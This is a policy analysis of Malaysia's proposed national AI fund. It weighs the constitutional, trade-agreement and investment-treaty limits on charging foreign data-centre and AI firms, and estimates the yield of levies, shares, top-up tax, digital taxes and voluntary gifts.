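Anwar told Parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said he did not expect a problem because "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He refused to apply the same limit to companies from China or elsewhere. The condition affects chip factories more than data centres, but it gives some idea of how he negotiates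 with Washington.

Anwar gave way over American companies but not over companies from other countries. An AI fund would probably depend heavily on money from American companies, over which he has just shown the least willingness to resist.

American technology companies that hope to win work on Malaysia's national AI cloud, a publicly backed computing service, also have a reason to stay on good terms with Anwar. The United States is putting US$50 million (about RM205 million) into the project, and American companies will be able to take part, according to the Thai news outlet bangkokbiznews (2026). Malaysia is investing RM2 billion, although that is small next to what the companies are spending on data centres.

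### Google's investment

Google's decision to invest US$15 billion in Malaysia is weak evidence that the fund has not frightened investors because, by Anwar's account, the company made it at least a week before he spoke about the fund on television. He said on 1 December that Google had decided to go ahead during a visit two to three weeks earlier, AsiaOne reported, which would be around 10 to 17 November. The decision also followed nearly two years of talks. Google has probably spent little of the money so far, so it could still scale back the project if it disliked the terms of a fund.

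The talks do show that a large foreign company will pay for something that also benefits the public. Anwar said he had proposed that Google invest in water infrastructure for its data centre in Negeri Sembilan, a state south of Kuala Lumpur, with the surplus water going to residents. "We did not have to make the investment ourselves," he said. But Google needed the water anyway, so it had a much stronger reason to agree than it would have for paying into a fund. Malaysia might do better to ask for more such contributions before construction starts, when a company has something to gain from agreeing quickly.

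Anwar also called for training targets, such as 600 people in the first year and 1,500 in the next. These are large targets for an industry with few permanent jobs. Companies may accept them more readily than a cash payment, because they can hire some of the people they train.

Electricity prices may provide a better test than the minimum wage. On the same day, Anwar said the government was considering a tiered tariff under which companies with substantial profits could pay more than households. He had asked Tenaga and others to study it. A higher tariff would cost data centres far more than the minimum wage does, and it would apply to finished centres as well as new ones. A centre that used 100 megawatts all year would pay almost RM9 million more for each extra sen per kilowatt-hour. If companies paid an extra 3 or 4 sen and kept building, that would be much stronger evidence that they would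 also accept having to contribute RM30 million a year to a fund.

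## Could Malaysia legally make foreign AI firms pay into a fund?

Malaysia could legally make foreign AI firms pay into a fund if Parliament passed a law that charged every large data centre on the same terms. It could not take a company's shares without paying for them, and a charge on foreign companies alone would probably break some of Malaysia's trade and investment agreements. Without a new law, the government can ask or bargain for money, but it has few ways to force anyone to pay.

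Malaysian courts would enforce a levy that broke one of those agreements, because they apply a treaty only after Parliament has passed a law to give it effect. But Malaysia would face consequences abroad, such as higher American tariffs or an order from international arbitrators to pay damages.

### What needs an Act of Parliament

Article 96 of the *Federal Constitution* forbids any federal tax "except by or under the authority of federal law". The words "or under" allow Parliament to pass an Act and leave a minister to set the rate. Anwar could therefore use a new Act or a power that an existing Act already gives a minister, but not a cabinet decision alone.

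The government could not avoid this rule by calling the payment a contribution. Just after the First World War, Britain's food controller licensed Wilts United Dairies to buy milk on condition that it paid twopence a gallon. The company later refused to pay, and in 1922 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the payment was a tax Parliament had never authorised, even though the company had agreed to it. Malaysian judges often find British decisions persuasive, though they are not bound by them.

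Suppose Malaysia's investment authority required every data centre applicant to pay RM30 million a year into the AI fund as a condition of approval. A court could well call that payment a tax, because the company could not open a data centre without approval and would get no service for its money.

Making the payment a condition of a tax break is legally safer. The owner of the RM10 billion centre in the earlier example could turn down the allowance, pay ordinary company tax and still open the centre. If it took the allowance, it would be agreeing to pay RM30 million in exchange. A court might still ask whether the law behind the incentive lets a minister demand cash for an unrelated fund, so the government would be wise to amend that law first.

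The Malay report of Anwar's remarks quoted him as "not waiting about the law". If he meant bargaining over new tax breaks, he could probably start now, but adding a charge to every approval would invite a lawsuit. He could not charge centres that are already open unless an existing Act allowed it.

Companies can also give money voluntarily, though one that did would probably expect a favour in return. Under Article 97, money the federal government receives goes into its main account, the Consolidated Fund, unless a law provides otherwise. A donor that wanted its money to reach the AI fund could instead give it to a separate foundation or state-owned company.

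Passing a law would also take some time. Only a minister can introduce a tax bill, and it has to start in the House of Representatives. The Senate can delay a bill that deals only with money by no more than about a month, so drafting the law and consulting companies would take longer.

### Taking shares

Article 13 forbids any law for the compulsory acquisition or use of property "without adequate compensation". It protects every "person", which includes foreigners and, generally, companies.

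An ordinary tax does not breach this rule, or the government could not tax anyone. But a law that made a company hand over half its shares for nothing would almost certainly breach it. The government could describe the transfer as a tax paid in shares, as Sanders does, but a judge would probably look at what the company had lost rather than what the transfer was called.

Malaysia could take the shares and pay for them. In the earlier example of a subsidiary whose shares were worth about RM1 billion, half would cost about RM500 million. The fund would then own shares bought at a fair price, but it would have collected nothing from the company. Parliament could instead amend Article 13 with a two-thirds majority in each house, but that would alarm other property owners in the country.

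### Land, water and the states

The Constitution gives the states control of land and rivers, and they keep the revenue from their land. Johor could raise the land rent on data centres or attach new conditions to a site, but the money would go to Johor, and the federal government could not order the state to pass it on to a national fund. The federal and state governments have shared responsibility for water supply in Peninsular Malaysia since 2005, so a company deals with both a federal regulator and a state water company.

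Both governments could end up charging the same centre. In the earlier example, a company choosing between Johor and Thailand would accept a charge of up to RM50 million a year. If the federal government charged RM30 million and Johor added another RM30 million, the company would build in Thailand and neither government would collect anything. Anwar would do well to agree on a split with the states before announcing a rate.

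Sarawak, which expects part of the possible US$50 billion investment, has its own electricity company, so the government could not collect a levy there through Tenaga's bills. A federal tax could still apply in Sarawak, but someone other than Tenaga would have to collect it.

### The Universal Service Provision Fund

Malaysia already has a fund that technology companies must pay into. The Universal Service Provision (USP) Fund was set up in 2002 under the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, and the communications regulator, MCMC, runs it. The fund pays for mobile towers, rural broadband, undersea cables to islands, and centres where people in poor or remote areas can use computers.

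Telecoms companies with more than RM2 million a year in net revenue pay 6% of their weighted net revenue into the USP Fund. The regulator sets a weight for each type of service and multiplies the revenue from that service by it. A company with RM100 million of net revenue would pay RM6 million if the weight were one and nothing if it were zero. The fund had accumulated RM9.1 billion by December 2023, according to *The economic impact of imposing contributions to the USP Fund* (Teo, Osman and colleagues, 2025).

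Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, started with a weight of zero. LHAG's *Regulation of Cloud Services to be Enforced April 2022* (2022) says that Malaysia waived the contribution and allowed full foreign ownership when it began licensing them in 2022. A ministerial direction ended the waiver on 24 July 2024, according to the legal publisher Chambers, and licensed cloud companies were to contribute from 2025.

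The minister could make this change without a new Act because Parliament had authorised the fund long before, so bringing in a new industry took only a direction. The government used the same Act again in December 2025 to declare every messaging and social media service with at least eight million users licensed from January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC’s announcement* (2025). The Communications Ministry, one of the two ministries now studying the AI fund, is therefore familiar with this method.

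But the ministry could not turn the USP Fund into an AI wealth fund this way. The fund's projects have to serve areas and groups with poor access to communications, so a payment to every Malaysian would not qualify unless Parliament changed the Act.

The licence rules also leave gaps. A foreign cloud company with no Malaysian subsidiary does not need a licence, even if it sells to Malaysians from a data centre in Johor, though the centre's operator needs one if it helps the foreign company sell computing power or software platforms in Malaysia. A company that used its own centre only to train its own AI models might not be selling a cloud service. A levy on data centres would be harder to avoid.

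Teo and colleagues, consultants hired by Malaysia's technology industry association, want the government to drop the cloud contribution. They point out that telecoms companies can draw on the fund to build rural towers, while cloud companies pay in and get nothing back. This is a fair objection to using a telecoms fund, but it would apply to almost any tax, since companies rarely get back what they pay for services such as schools.

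Their economic warning is less convincing. They estimate that the contribution would have cost cloud customers about RM250 million in 2024, when they spent RM12.1 billion. A price increase of about 2% seems too small to drive much of the industry to Thailand or Indonesia. Their complaint about broken promises is stronger, because the government waived the charge in 2022 and reversed itself two years later. Companies will remember that reversal when Anwar offers them a fixed rate for the AI fund.

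### What Malaysia promised the United States

American companies objected to the contribution too. In October 2025 their industry group, CCIA, asked in *Malaysia's Barriers to U.S. Digital Service Suppliers* (2025) for cloud and data-hosting companies to be exempt. On 26 October, Anwar and President Trump signed a trade agreement that gave American cloud companies this exemption.

Article 3.1 of the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, published in full by Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI), bars Malaysia from taxing digital services, or imposing anything similar, in ways that "discriminate against U.S. companies in law or in fact". Malaysia could still tax American companies if it taxed others equally. But a tax that looks neutral can discriminate "in fact" if it falls mainly on American companies, as a levy on any company with US$10 billion of worldwide AI revenue would. A levy on every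 data centre above 50 megawatts would be easier to defend, since Chinese, Singaporean and Malaysian companies run large centres too.

The promise about funds is stricter. In a joint statement accompanying the agreement, Malaysia promised not to require American "cloud service providers to pay into Malaysia's domestic fund". This covers even non-discriminatory requirements, so American cloud companies would be exempt even if every Malaysian one had to pay.

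It is unclear whether this commitment would cover a new AI fund. "Malaysia's domestic fund" seems to mean the USP Fund, the only one that was charging cloud companies at the time. The details are in an annex, where Malaysia agreed to remove a contribution requirement for American cloud and social media companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade including cybersecurity*. Wong (2025), in *Malaysia-US Trade Deal*, describes this as an exemption from paying into "a domestic fund in order to operate in Malaysia". If the annex also says "a domestic fund" rather than "Malaysia's domestic fund", Washington could argue that it covers an AI fund too.

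The two governments also describe the tax promise differently. The US trade representative's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, says Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes, but omits that the promise covers only discriminatory ones. Malaysia's trade ministry says in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that the agreement "does not limit Malaysia's taxing powers". The wording of Article 3.1 supports Malaysia on digital taxes, but the ministry's answer does not address the promise about funds, which would limit what Malaysia could charge.

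Malaysia might avoid the problem by charging data centres an ordinary tax. The revenue would go into the general budget, and Parliament would vote money for the AI fund each year, so no American company would pay into a fund. Article 3.5 confirms that Malaysia may put internal taxes on electronic transmissions if it follows world trade rules on equal treatment. The US government might complain that the result was the same, but Malaysia would have the better legal argument. However, a future government could stop the annual transfer.

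Article 3.4 would also rule out some payments in kind. Malaysia could not make an American company share its source code or other proprietary technology as a condition of doing business.

### Whether the agreement is in force

The agreement is not in force, as far as the public record shows. It takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm in writing that they have finished their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. It was still unratified in June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). In July, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government would consult MPs before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). Searches found no later report of ratification.

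Johari caused some of the confusion. The US Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that Trump had no authority for many of his tariffs, including the 19% rate Malaysia had negotiated. Johari then called the agreement "null and void" (The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026)). His ministry soon said he had misspoken (Particle.news' *Malaysia Seeks Clarity From Washington*), and he said Malaysia had received no official notice of cancellation (Free Malaysia Today's *No US notice on trade deal despite court ruling, says Johari* (2026)).

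Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* argues that the ruling removed the agreement's legal foundation. The ruling did remove the main thing Malaysia was getting in return. But neither government appears to have withdrawn, and both still use the agreement in negotiations.

So Malaysia is not yet bound by its promises on taxes and funds. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty has a much weaker duty while it decides whether to ratify, which is that it should not defeat the treaty's purpose. It is unclear whether American cloud companies pay into the USP Fund today. The previous trade minister, Tengku Zafrul, said the government would stop requiring them to, according to The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal*. The government could have done so without ratifying the deal.

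The United States can punish Malaysia whatever the agreement's legal status. On 25 November, the day Anwar spoke about the AI fund, the US trade representative proposed extra tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods. The rate could rise to 25% if Washington is dissatisfied with the talks and with Malaysia's commitments under the agreement, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Only an earlier 10% tariff, which concerns forced labour, is in effect. Johari told Parliament on 1 December that adding the 18% would bring the total to 28%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026).

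Johari wants the United States to keep to the 19% tariff ceiling he says it promised. His legal case is weak because the agreement is unratified and expressly allows either country to impose additional tariffs against unfair trade practices. Malaysia therefore has to persuade Washington, and a new charge on Google or Microsoft would not help.

If the levy led Washington to raise tariffs on Malaysian goods by even one percentage point, Malaysia could lose more than the fund gained. Malaysia exported RM198.65 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, according to the trade ministry, so an extra percentage point on all of them would come to about RM2 billion a year. American importers would pay it first, and some goods may be exempt, but Malaysian exporters would bear part of the cost through lower prices or lost sales. The levy in the earlier example, with 25 data centres paying RM30 million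 each, would raise RM750 million.

The final tariff is due in the first quarter of 2027, which gives Anwar a good reason not to announce a rate before then. The ministries can study the fund in the meantime.

### What investment treaties protect

Malaysia has investment treaties with dozens of countries and belongs to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Singapore and Canada. These agreements often let a foreign company take a government to international arbitration instead of suing in local courts.

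The United States has no such treaty with Malaysia and is not in the CPTPP, so Google could not bring a claim as an American company. An American company that invested through a Singapore subsidiary might be able to bring one if the subsidiary did real business in Singapore. SoftBank is Japanese, so it would have a more direct route to a claim.

The treaties usually allow a government to take, or expropriate, an investment only for a public purpose, without discrimination, and with fair compensation. Expropriation can also be indirect, when a government leaves a company its property but destroys nearly all of the property's value.

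A tax has to be extreme to count as indirect expropriation. Ecuador once took 99% of the extra revenue that oil companies earned when the price rose above a set level. The American company Burlington Resources brought a case against Ecuador, and in 2012 the arbitrators decided that this tax alone was not expropriation, because the company could still make a return. They ruled against Ecuador over its later takeover of the oil fields. A levy of RM30 million on a data centre with a taxable income of RM400 million would take 7.5% of that income, far below Ecuador's rate.

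Another common rule, national treatment, requires a government to treat foreign investors at least as well as local ones in similar circumstances. Treaties often exempt some taxes from this rule. Under the CPTPP, the rule generally covers taxes on electricity use but not taxes on profits, so Malaysia would have more freedom to vary its company tax than to charge foreign data centres extra for power.

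Treaties also require "fair and equitable treatment", which can protect a company that relied on a specific promise. If an approval letter guaranteed a centre no new charges for ten years, its owner could have a strong claim against a levy in year three. The claim would be weak if the company had only hoped its taxes would stay low. The ministries should read the existing approval letters before they decide whether finished centres must pay.

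### Three ways to charge

| Measure | Constitution | US agreement, if it took effect | Investment treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on every large data centre | Allowed under an Act | Probably allowed as an ordinary tax, doubtful as a direct payment into a fund | Low risk at a moderate rate |
| Charge on foreign companies only | Probably allowed under an Act | Barred for American companies if it is a digital tax or similar | High risk of claims, except for some taxes on profits |
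| Transfer of shares without payment | Barred by Article 13 | No specific ban, but likely retaliation | Expropriation, so Malaysia would owe compensation |

The general levy is clearly the safest option. Its main disadvantage is that Malaysian data centre companies would have to pay it too, and they would probably lobby against it. Anwar could reduce this problem by exempting small centres, whoever owned them. He should not set the threshold just above the size of the largest Malaysian centre, because arbitrators would probably notice that only foreign companies had to pay.

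A charge only on foreign firms would be more popular at home, but Malaysia would lose its best defence, which is that everyone pays. Under the Constitution, all persons are equal before the law. Courts generally allow Parliament to treat groups differently for a good reason, but foreign firms' ability to pay might not be a good enough one.

Malaysia may also feel pressure to exempt American companies from a general levy, as it promised to do with the USP Fund. Such an exemption could be worse than having no levy. If ten of the 25 centres in the example were American, the fund would lose RM300 million of its RM750 million a year. Wong asked in 2025 whether Malaysian cloud companies would get the same USP exemption as their American rivals, and the question would surely come up again. Japanese and Singaporean companies could claim a legal right to the exemption, since many treaties entitle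 a country's investors to the best treatment that Malaysia gives any other foreigners.

If Anwar wants the fund to own shares, he could require new data centre companies to offer it a minority stake at a fair price. Malaysia already requires some businesses in other industries to be partly owned by Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples), and it kept those rules in the negotiations with Washington, The Sun reported. A company that disliked the condition could decline to build. Malaysia would still have to raise the money to buy the stake first.

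## Where could the money come from, and how much would each source yield?

The government has not published a plan for financing the AI fund, so the sources here are only options and the sums illustrate their scale. A small levy on data centres' electricity would be the most practical new source, but at today's usage it would raise only about RM9 a year per citizen. Shares in the world's leading AI companies could earn much more, but Malaysia would first have to find the money to buy them.

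The yields in the table assume 31 million citizens and a 4% payout rule for anything the fund owns.

| Source | Illustration | Yield a year | Per citizen | How steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity levy | 3 sen per kilowatt-hour on the centres' use in April 2026 | RM290 million | RM9 | Fairly steady |
| Shares in local data centres | Half the shares, for free, if a third of approved investment goes ahead | RM720 million | RM23 | Unsteady |
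| Top-up tax | 13 centres that cost RM10 billion each | RM0–290 million | RM0–9 | Depends on profits and the age of the equipment |
| Tax on digital services | One extra percentage point on cloud sales | RM121 million | RM4 | Steady |
| Voluntary contributions | A gift worth 1% of Google's planned investment | RM24 million | 79 sen | Depends on further gifts to grow |
| AI shares worldwide | RM10 billion of public money | RM400 million | RM13 | Share prices can fall sharply |

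### What RM100 a year would take

Paying every citizen RM100 a year, about 6% of one month's minimum wage, would cost RM3.1 billion a year. Under a 4% payout rule, the fund would need to hold RM77.5 billion, equal to about 17% of the 2027 budget.

The size of the fund needed depends heavily on the payout rate. At 5%, it would need RM62 billion, and at 3%, RM103 billion. The number of people paid matters less. Paying all of Malaysia's residents, about 35 million according to AsiaOne, would raise the cost to RM3.5 billion a year and the fund to RM87.5 billion.

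The government could also pay out new revenue as it arrived, without building up a fund. It would need RM3.1 billion every year, or 0.7% of the 2027 budget. Citizens would get their money sooner, but the payments would stop if the revenue did. A fund takes much longer to build and can keep paying after the data centres have closed.

### A levy on electricity

The government could charge data centres a fixed number of sen for every kilowatt-hour they use. Tenaga already meters most of them, so it could add the levy to their bills.

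If Malaysia had 1,000 megawatts of data centres running at 70% of capacity on average, they would use about 6.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year (700 megawatts for 8,760 hours). Each sen of levy per kilowatt-hour would raise about RM61 million a year, or about RM2 per citizen.

Tenaga once expected its data centres to run at about that level. In September 2024 they were using only 248 megawatts, but Tenaga's managers thought they would reach 60–70% of connected capacity by the end of the year, according to The Star's *Higher power needs from data centres to lift TNB* (2024). With 1,700 megawatts connected, that meant at least 1,020 megawatts. The centres did not reach that load until early 2026. They were using 485 megawatts in March 2025 and 1,054 megawatts in March 2026, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*.

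By then Tenaga was supplying 36 projects with a maximum demand of 4,500 megawatts, according to The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026). They were using about 23% of that maximum. A forecast that assumed they used 70% would overstate the levy's revenue threefold.

Actual use is a safer basis. Data centres used 1,102 megawatts in April 2026, which would come to about 9.7 billion kilowatt-hours over a full year. Each sen would then raise RM97 million, or about RM3 per citizen. (The government's approved maximum in April, about 2,040 megawatts, is well below Tenaga's 4,500, probably because it leaves out power reserved for later phases.)

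| Electricity use | Billion kilowatt-hours a year | One sen raises | Per citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts at 70% | 6.1 | RM61 million | RM2 |
| Use in April 2026 | 9.7 | RM97 million | RM3 |
| Energy ministry's forecast for 2027 | 17.5 | RM175 million | RM6 |
| BMI's forecast for Johor's new centres in 2031 | 30 | RM300 million | RM10 |
| Energy ministry's high forecast for 2035 | 73.3 | RM733 million | RM24 |

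The high forecast comes from a parliamentary answer in July. The ministry said data centres could use up to 31% of all electricity in 2035, up from 7% in 2026, according to Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026). Xinhua reported BMI's lower figure, which covers only Johor.

The ministry seems to expect data centres' electricity use to level off after 2035, and the levy's revenue would do the same. In November it forecast that data centres would make up 11% of demand in 2027 and 21% by 2050, according to The Straits Times. That looks much lower than the earlier forecast, but total demand will also be much higher by 2050. If average demand that year is about 80% of the peak, as the July figures imply for 2035, 21% comes to about 74 billion kilowatt-hours, almost exactly the amount forecast for 2035.

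To pay every citizen RM100 at April's level of electricity use, the government would have to charge data centres 32 sen per kilowatt-hour. This would raise their bills by 80% at the assumed electricity price of 40 sen. A centre that drew 100 megawatts all year would owe RM280 million. In the earlier example of a company choosing between Johor and Thailand, Malaysia could charge no more than RM50 million a year. A levy of 3 sen would cost the 100-megawatt centre about RM26 million a year, which it might accept.

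### Who would pay the levy

The operator would pay the levy and then try to charge its customers more. A foreign cloud company might absorb the cost or raise prices in several countries. Some customers are Malaysian firms, so Malaysians would bear a small part of it.

The levy would not depend on profit. YTL Power, a Malaysian utility group, has 150 megawatts of data centres. If they drew that much power all year, a 3-sen levy would cost RM39 million. The business earned RM244 million before tax in the quarter to June 2026, four times as much as in the previous quarter, according to BusinessToday's *Malaysia’s Energy Sector Receive Fresh Boost From DC Growth* (2026). The levy would take 4% of the year's earnings at the June quarter's rate of profit, but up to 17% at the previous quarter's rate.

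This makes the levy hard on centres that are still filling up, but also difficult to avoid. A multinational can move profit to another country by changing the prices its subsidiaries charge each other, but it can't change a meter reading that way.

However, some centres may not buy their electricity from the grid. In November, a subsidiary of Tenaga and two other companies agreed to explore an off-grid supply of up to 1,300 megawatts for an AI data centre park in Pahang, according to The Star's *Citaglobal, TNB Genco team up for TIZA AI data centre park* (2026). If the park used 70% of that capacity, a levy that covered only grid electricity would lose RM80 million a year for each sen charged per kilowatt-hour. More centres may generate electricity on site, because BMI says new ones must show that they have their own power and water before they connect to the grid, Xinhua reported. The law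 should therefore apply the levy to all the electricity a centre uses, whoever produces it.

Malaysia also plans a separate wholesale electricity market for large users, The Straits Times reported. A levy fixed in sen would work there too, because it doesn't depend on the price. The tiered tariff that Anwar has asked Tenaga to study is a bigger complication, because data centres would pay it and the levy on the same bill. The government should decide how much they can afford in total before it sets either charge.

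### A charge on reserved power

The government could instead charge data centres for the power they reserve. At RM100,000 a year for each megawatt, the 4,500 megawatts of planned supply would yield RM450 million a year, or about RM15 per citizen. Depending on the wording of Tenaga's supply contracts, the charge might cover only the 2,040 megawatts approved in April, which would yield RM204 million, or about RM7 per citizen.

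A data centre that used all its reserved power would pay the equivalent of 1.1 sen per kilowatt-hour, while one that used a quarter of it would pay 4.6 sen. This would discourage companies from hoarding power. It would also be hard on new centres with few customers, so the government might give each centre two or three years before charging the full rate.

Revenue would be steadier than from a levy on use because it wouldn't fall when use did, but it would last only as long as the contracts. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* reported that some operators make shorter-term commitments, which could make it harder to recover the cost of new power plants and grid lines. Such commitments could also leave the fund short of money.

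### Shares in local data centres

If the fund owned part of a data centre company, it would be entitled to part of the profit. The most generous estimate includes all RM385.7 billion of data centre investment that Malaysia has approved since 2021. If the fund owned half of that and paid out 4% of its share each year, it could distribute RM7.7 billion a year, or about RM249 per citizen.

The real figure would be far lower, partly because companies have not built most of the projects. AMRO expects 3,000 to 4,000 megawatts of capacity by 2029, about a quarter to a third of the 12,300 megawatts approved. If only a third of the investment goes ahead, the payment would fall from RM249 to RM83.

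Chips also lose value quickly. In the earlier example of a RM10 billion data centre, RM6 billion went on servers and chips that might last five or six years. If this equipment has lost half its value on average, the centre is worth RM7 billion and the payment falls to RM58.

Finally, companies borrow much of the money, and they have to pay their lenders before their shareholders. If their debts equal 60% of the centres' value, the payment falls to RM23. If foreign parent companies lend their Malaysian subsidiaries 90% of that value, it falls to about RM6.

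Even the RM23 depends on the fund getting the shares for free, and the Constitution would not allow the government to take them by force without paying. At a fair price, they would cost about RM18 billion. If the government borrowed that at 4%, the interest would use up the whole payout.

YTL Power's results suggest that some data centres earn a good deal more than 4%. If all 1,102 megawatts in use in April were as profitable as YTL's centres were in the June quarter, they would earn about RM7.2 billion a year before tax. Half of the profit left after 24% company tax would be RM2.7 billion, or RM88 per citizen.

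That estimate is probably much too high. YTL had just filled all its capacity, and its profit a quarter earlier would have given only RM21 per citizen by the same method. The fund also could not pay out all the profit, because the companies would need some to replace their chips. YTL's data centres belong to a Malaysian group, which keeps their profit in its own accounts, whereas a foreign parent can pay its Malaysian subsidiary just enough to cover costs and a small margin.

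The fund might do better to buy shares in the companies that supply the data centres. The Star's *DC investments shift value* (2026) reported that investment opportunities were moving from builders to companies with recurring revenue, such as utilities, renewable energy producers and connectivity operators. Tenaga's recurring earnings rose 5% in the first half of 2026, according to BusinessToday, and its electricity sales to commercial customers, including data centres, rose 14%. State investment funds own much of Tenaga, so Malaysians as a group already get some of this income.

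### Byrne's proposal: shares in return for public help

Companies might be more willing to give up shares through co-investment, in which the government contributes something of value alongside private investors and gets a stake in return. Liam Byrne, a British Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, proposed a form of this in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). He called for a National AI Dividend Fund, a permanent public fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private wealth.

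Byrne's argument depends less than Sanders's on who wrote the text that trained the models. In *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, Byrne (2026) points out that the government will supply grid connections, planning permission, research money, computing capacity and contracts, and that workers will have to find new ways to use AI. He also cites a King's College London poll in which 65% of British people expected the benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, while only 7% expected them to be shared fairly among everyone.

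Byrne would build on the existing UK Sovereign AI Fund, which has £500 million and invests £1 million to £10 million at a time, according to its *Backing British AI Startups*. At a 4% payout, £500 million would provide £20 million a year, or about 29 pence for each person in Britain, so the fund would have to be much larger to pay a noticeable dividend.

An early grid connection is probably the most valuable thing Malaysia's government could offer. Byrne notes that companies such as Microsoft have been offered British connection dates as late as 2033. The RM10 billion data centre in the earlier example has a taxable income of RM400 million a year, so opening two years sooner could be worth up to RM800 million to its owner. If the centre's debts were 60% of its cost, a 5% stake would be worth about RM200 million, so the owner might well give up that stake for an earlier connection.

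The fund would not get much from it at first. A RM200 million stake with a 4% payout would provide RM8 million a year. Thirteen such centres, costing about a third of all investment approved since 2021, would provide RM104 million a year, or just over RM3 per citizen. The company would bear the cost but get something useful in return.

The main danger is that officials would have a reason to keep ordinary power connections slow. If a company could get power quickly only by giving up shares, the government would earn more when the queue was longer. Tenaga could reduce this risk by publishing waiting times and the price of a faster connection.

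Malaysia could also exchange computing power for shares. *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence*, an article on the British party website Lib Dem Voice, suggests that companies give a modest equity stake in return for access to national computing infrastructure. Malaysia could offer this deal to local start-ups through its RM2 billion national AI cloud. The fund would then own shares in companies that develop AI models rather than in data centres. But most start-ups never make much money, and the successful ones might take ten years to pay anything.

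### Company tax and the top-up tax

The government could earmark for the fund the tax that data centre and AI companies pay on their profits. This would be easy to explain, since the companies that gained from AI would pay for the dividend. But earmarking an existing tax raises no new money. If Parliament moved RM500 million of company tax into the fund, the ordinary budget would have RM500 million less for schools and hospitals, and other taxpayers would eventually make up the difference.

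Malaysia's top-up tax looks like a better candidate because it took effect only in 2025. It is part of an international agreement and applies to multinationals with at least €750 million a year in worldwide revenue. If such a company's effective tax rate in Malaysia is below 15%, the government can charge extra tax to bring the rate up to 15%. Another country could often collect the money if Malaysia did not, so the tax does relatively little to drive companies away.

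However, the tax may raise nothing from a data centre. A company can first subtract from its profit a percentage of its local payroll and of the value of its buildings and equipment. The percentage for buildings and equipment is 7.2% in 2027 and falls to 5% by 2033. The deduction is meant to protect companies with real operations in a country. A data centre has an unusually large amount of equipment relative to its profit, so the deduction could leave no profit to tax.

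With a full investment allowance, for example, the RM10 billion centre would pay no ordinary company tax on its RM400 million profit. A simple 15% charge on that profit would collect RM60 million. But in 2027 the centre could subtract 7.2% of RM10 billion, or RM720 million, which is more than its whole profit, so it would owe no top-up tax.

If the centre's assets had fallen in value to RM5 billion by 2033, it could deduct only RM250 million. It would owe 15% of the remaining RM150 million, or RM22.5 million. Thirteen such centres would pay about RM290 million, or RM9 per citizen. If the owners bought new chips, the deduction would rise again, so the fund would get the least money when the industry was investing the most.

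The top-up tax should work better on companies that have offices but few machines. The 2027 budget offers a 5% rate on income from new global services hubs, Xinhua reported. A large multinational that earned RM100 million from such a hub could owe nearly RM10 million in top-up tax, after a small deduction for payroll and equipment. That income may have nothing to do with AI.

Cutting tax breaks would raise more than the top-up tax. At the normal rate of 24%, the thirteen centres would pay RM1.25 billion a year, or about RM40 per citizen. The government has already promised allowances to some companies for up to ten years, so it could cut them only for new projects, some of which would then go elsewhere. A levy of 3 sen per kilowatt-hour on 3,500 megawatts running at 70% of capacity would raise about RM640 million a year, or RM21 per citizen.

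Revenue from company tax would rise and fall with profits. Nobody outside the government can estimate it well, because the government has not published how much tax data centre companies pay. Gopalan has asked the government to publish the figure.

### A tax on digital services

Unlike an electricity levy, a tax on sales to Malaysian customers would raise money from AI companies that have no data centre in Malaysia.

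Malaysia already charges an 8% service tax on digital services that foreign companies sell to Malaysians. Raising the rate would be simpler than creating a new tax. Consultants hired by the technology industry estimate Malaysian spending on cloud services in 2024 at RM12.1 billion. One extra percentage point of tax on that spending would raise RM121 million, or about RM4 per citizen, if customers kept buying as much.

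A tax on AI subscriptions would add a little. If two million Malaysians paid RM50 a month for a chatbot, they would spend RM1.2 billion a year, and each percentage point of tax would raise RM12 million, or 39 sen per citizen. With ten million subscribers, each percentage point would raise about RM2 per citizen.

But Malaysians would probably pay most of this tax. Some countries instead charge large technology companies a percentage of their local revenue, but those companies can raise prices too. A family that received RM4 from the fund might already have paid RM6 more for its software. The tax would also make AI slightly more expensive for small firms, even though the Digital Ministry is looking for incentives to get them to use more of it.

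Sales are usually steadier than profits, so the tax would provide a reliable income. It would also grow as Malaysians used more AI, even if no more data centres were built in Johor. If Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States took effect, it would restrict taxes that discriminate against American companies, so the tax would have to apply equally to companies from other countries.

### Voluntary contributions

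AI companies could give the fund cash or shares. OpenAI has suggested something similar in the United States. *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026), from the British research institute IFOW, notes that Sanders, Trump and OpenAI all now support the principle of a financial return for the American public.

The companies have reasons to give besides generosity. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A company that gave Malaysia a large gift might expect faster approvals or weaker rules in return, and the public would bear the consequences of those favours.

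Gifts would have to be huge to fund a noticeable dividend. If Google gave Malaysia 1% of its planned US$15 billion investment, the fund would receive about RM610 million. At a 4% payout, it could distribute RM24 million a year, or 79 sen per citizen.

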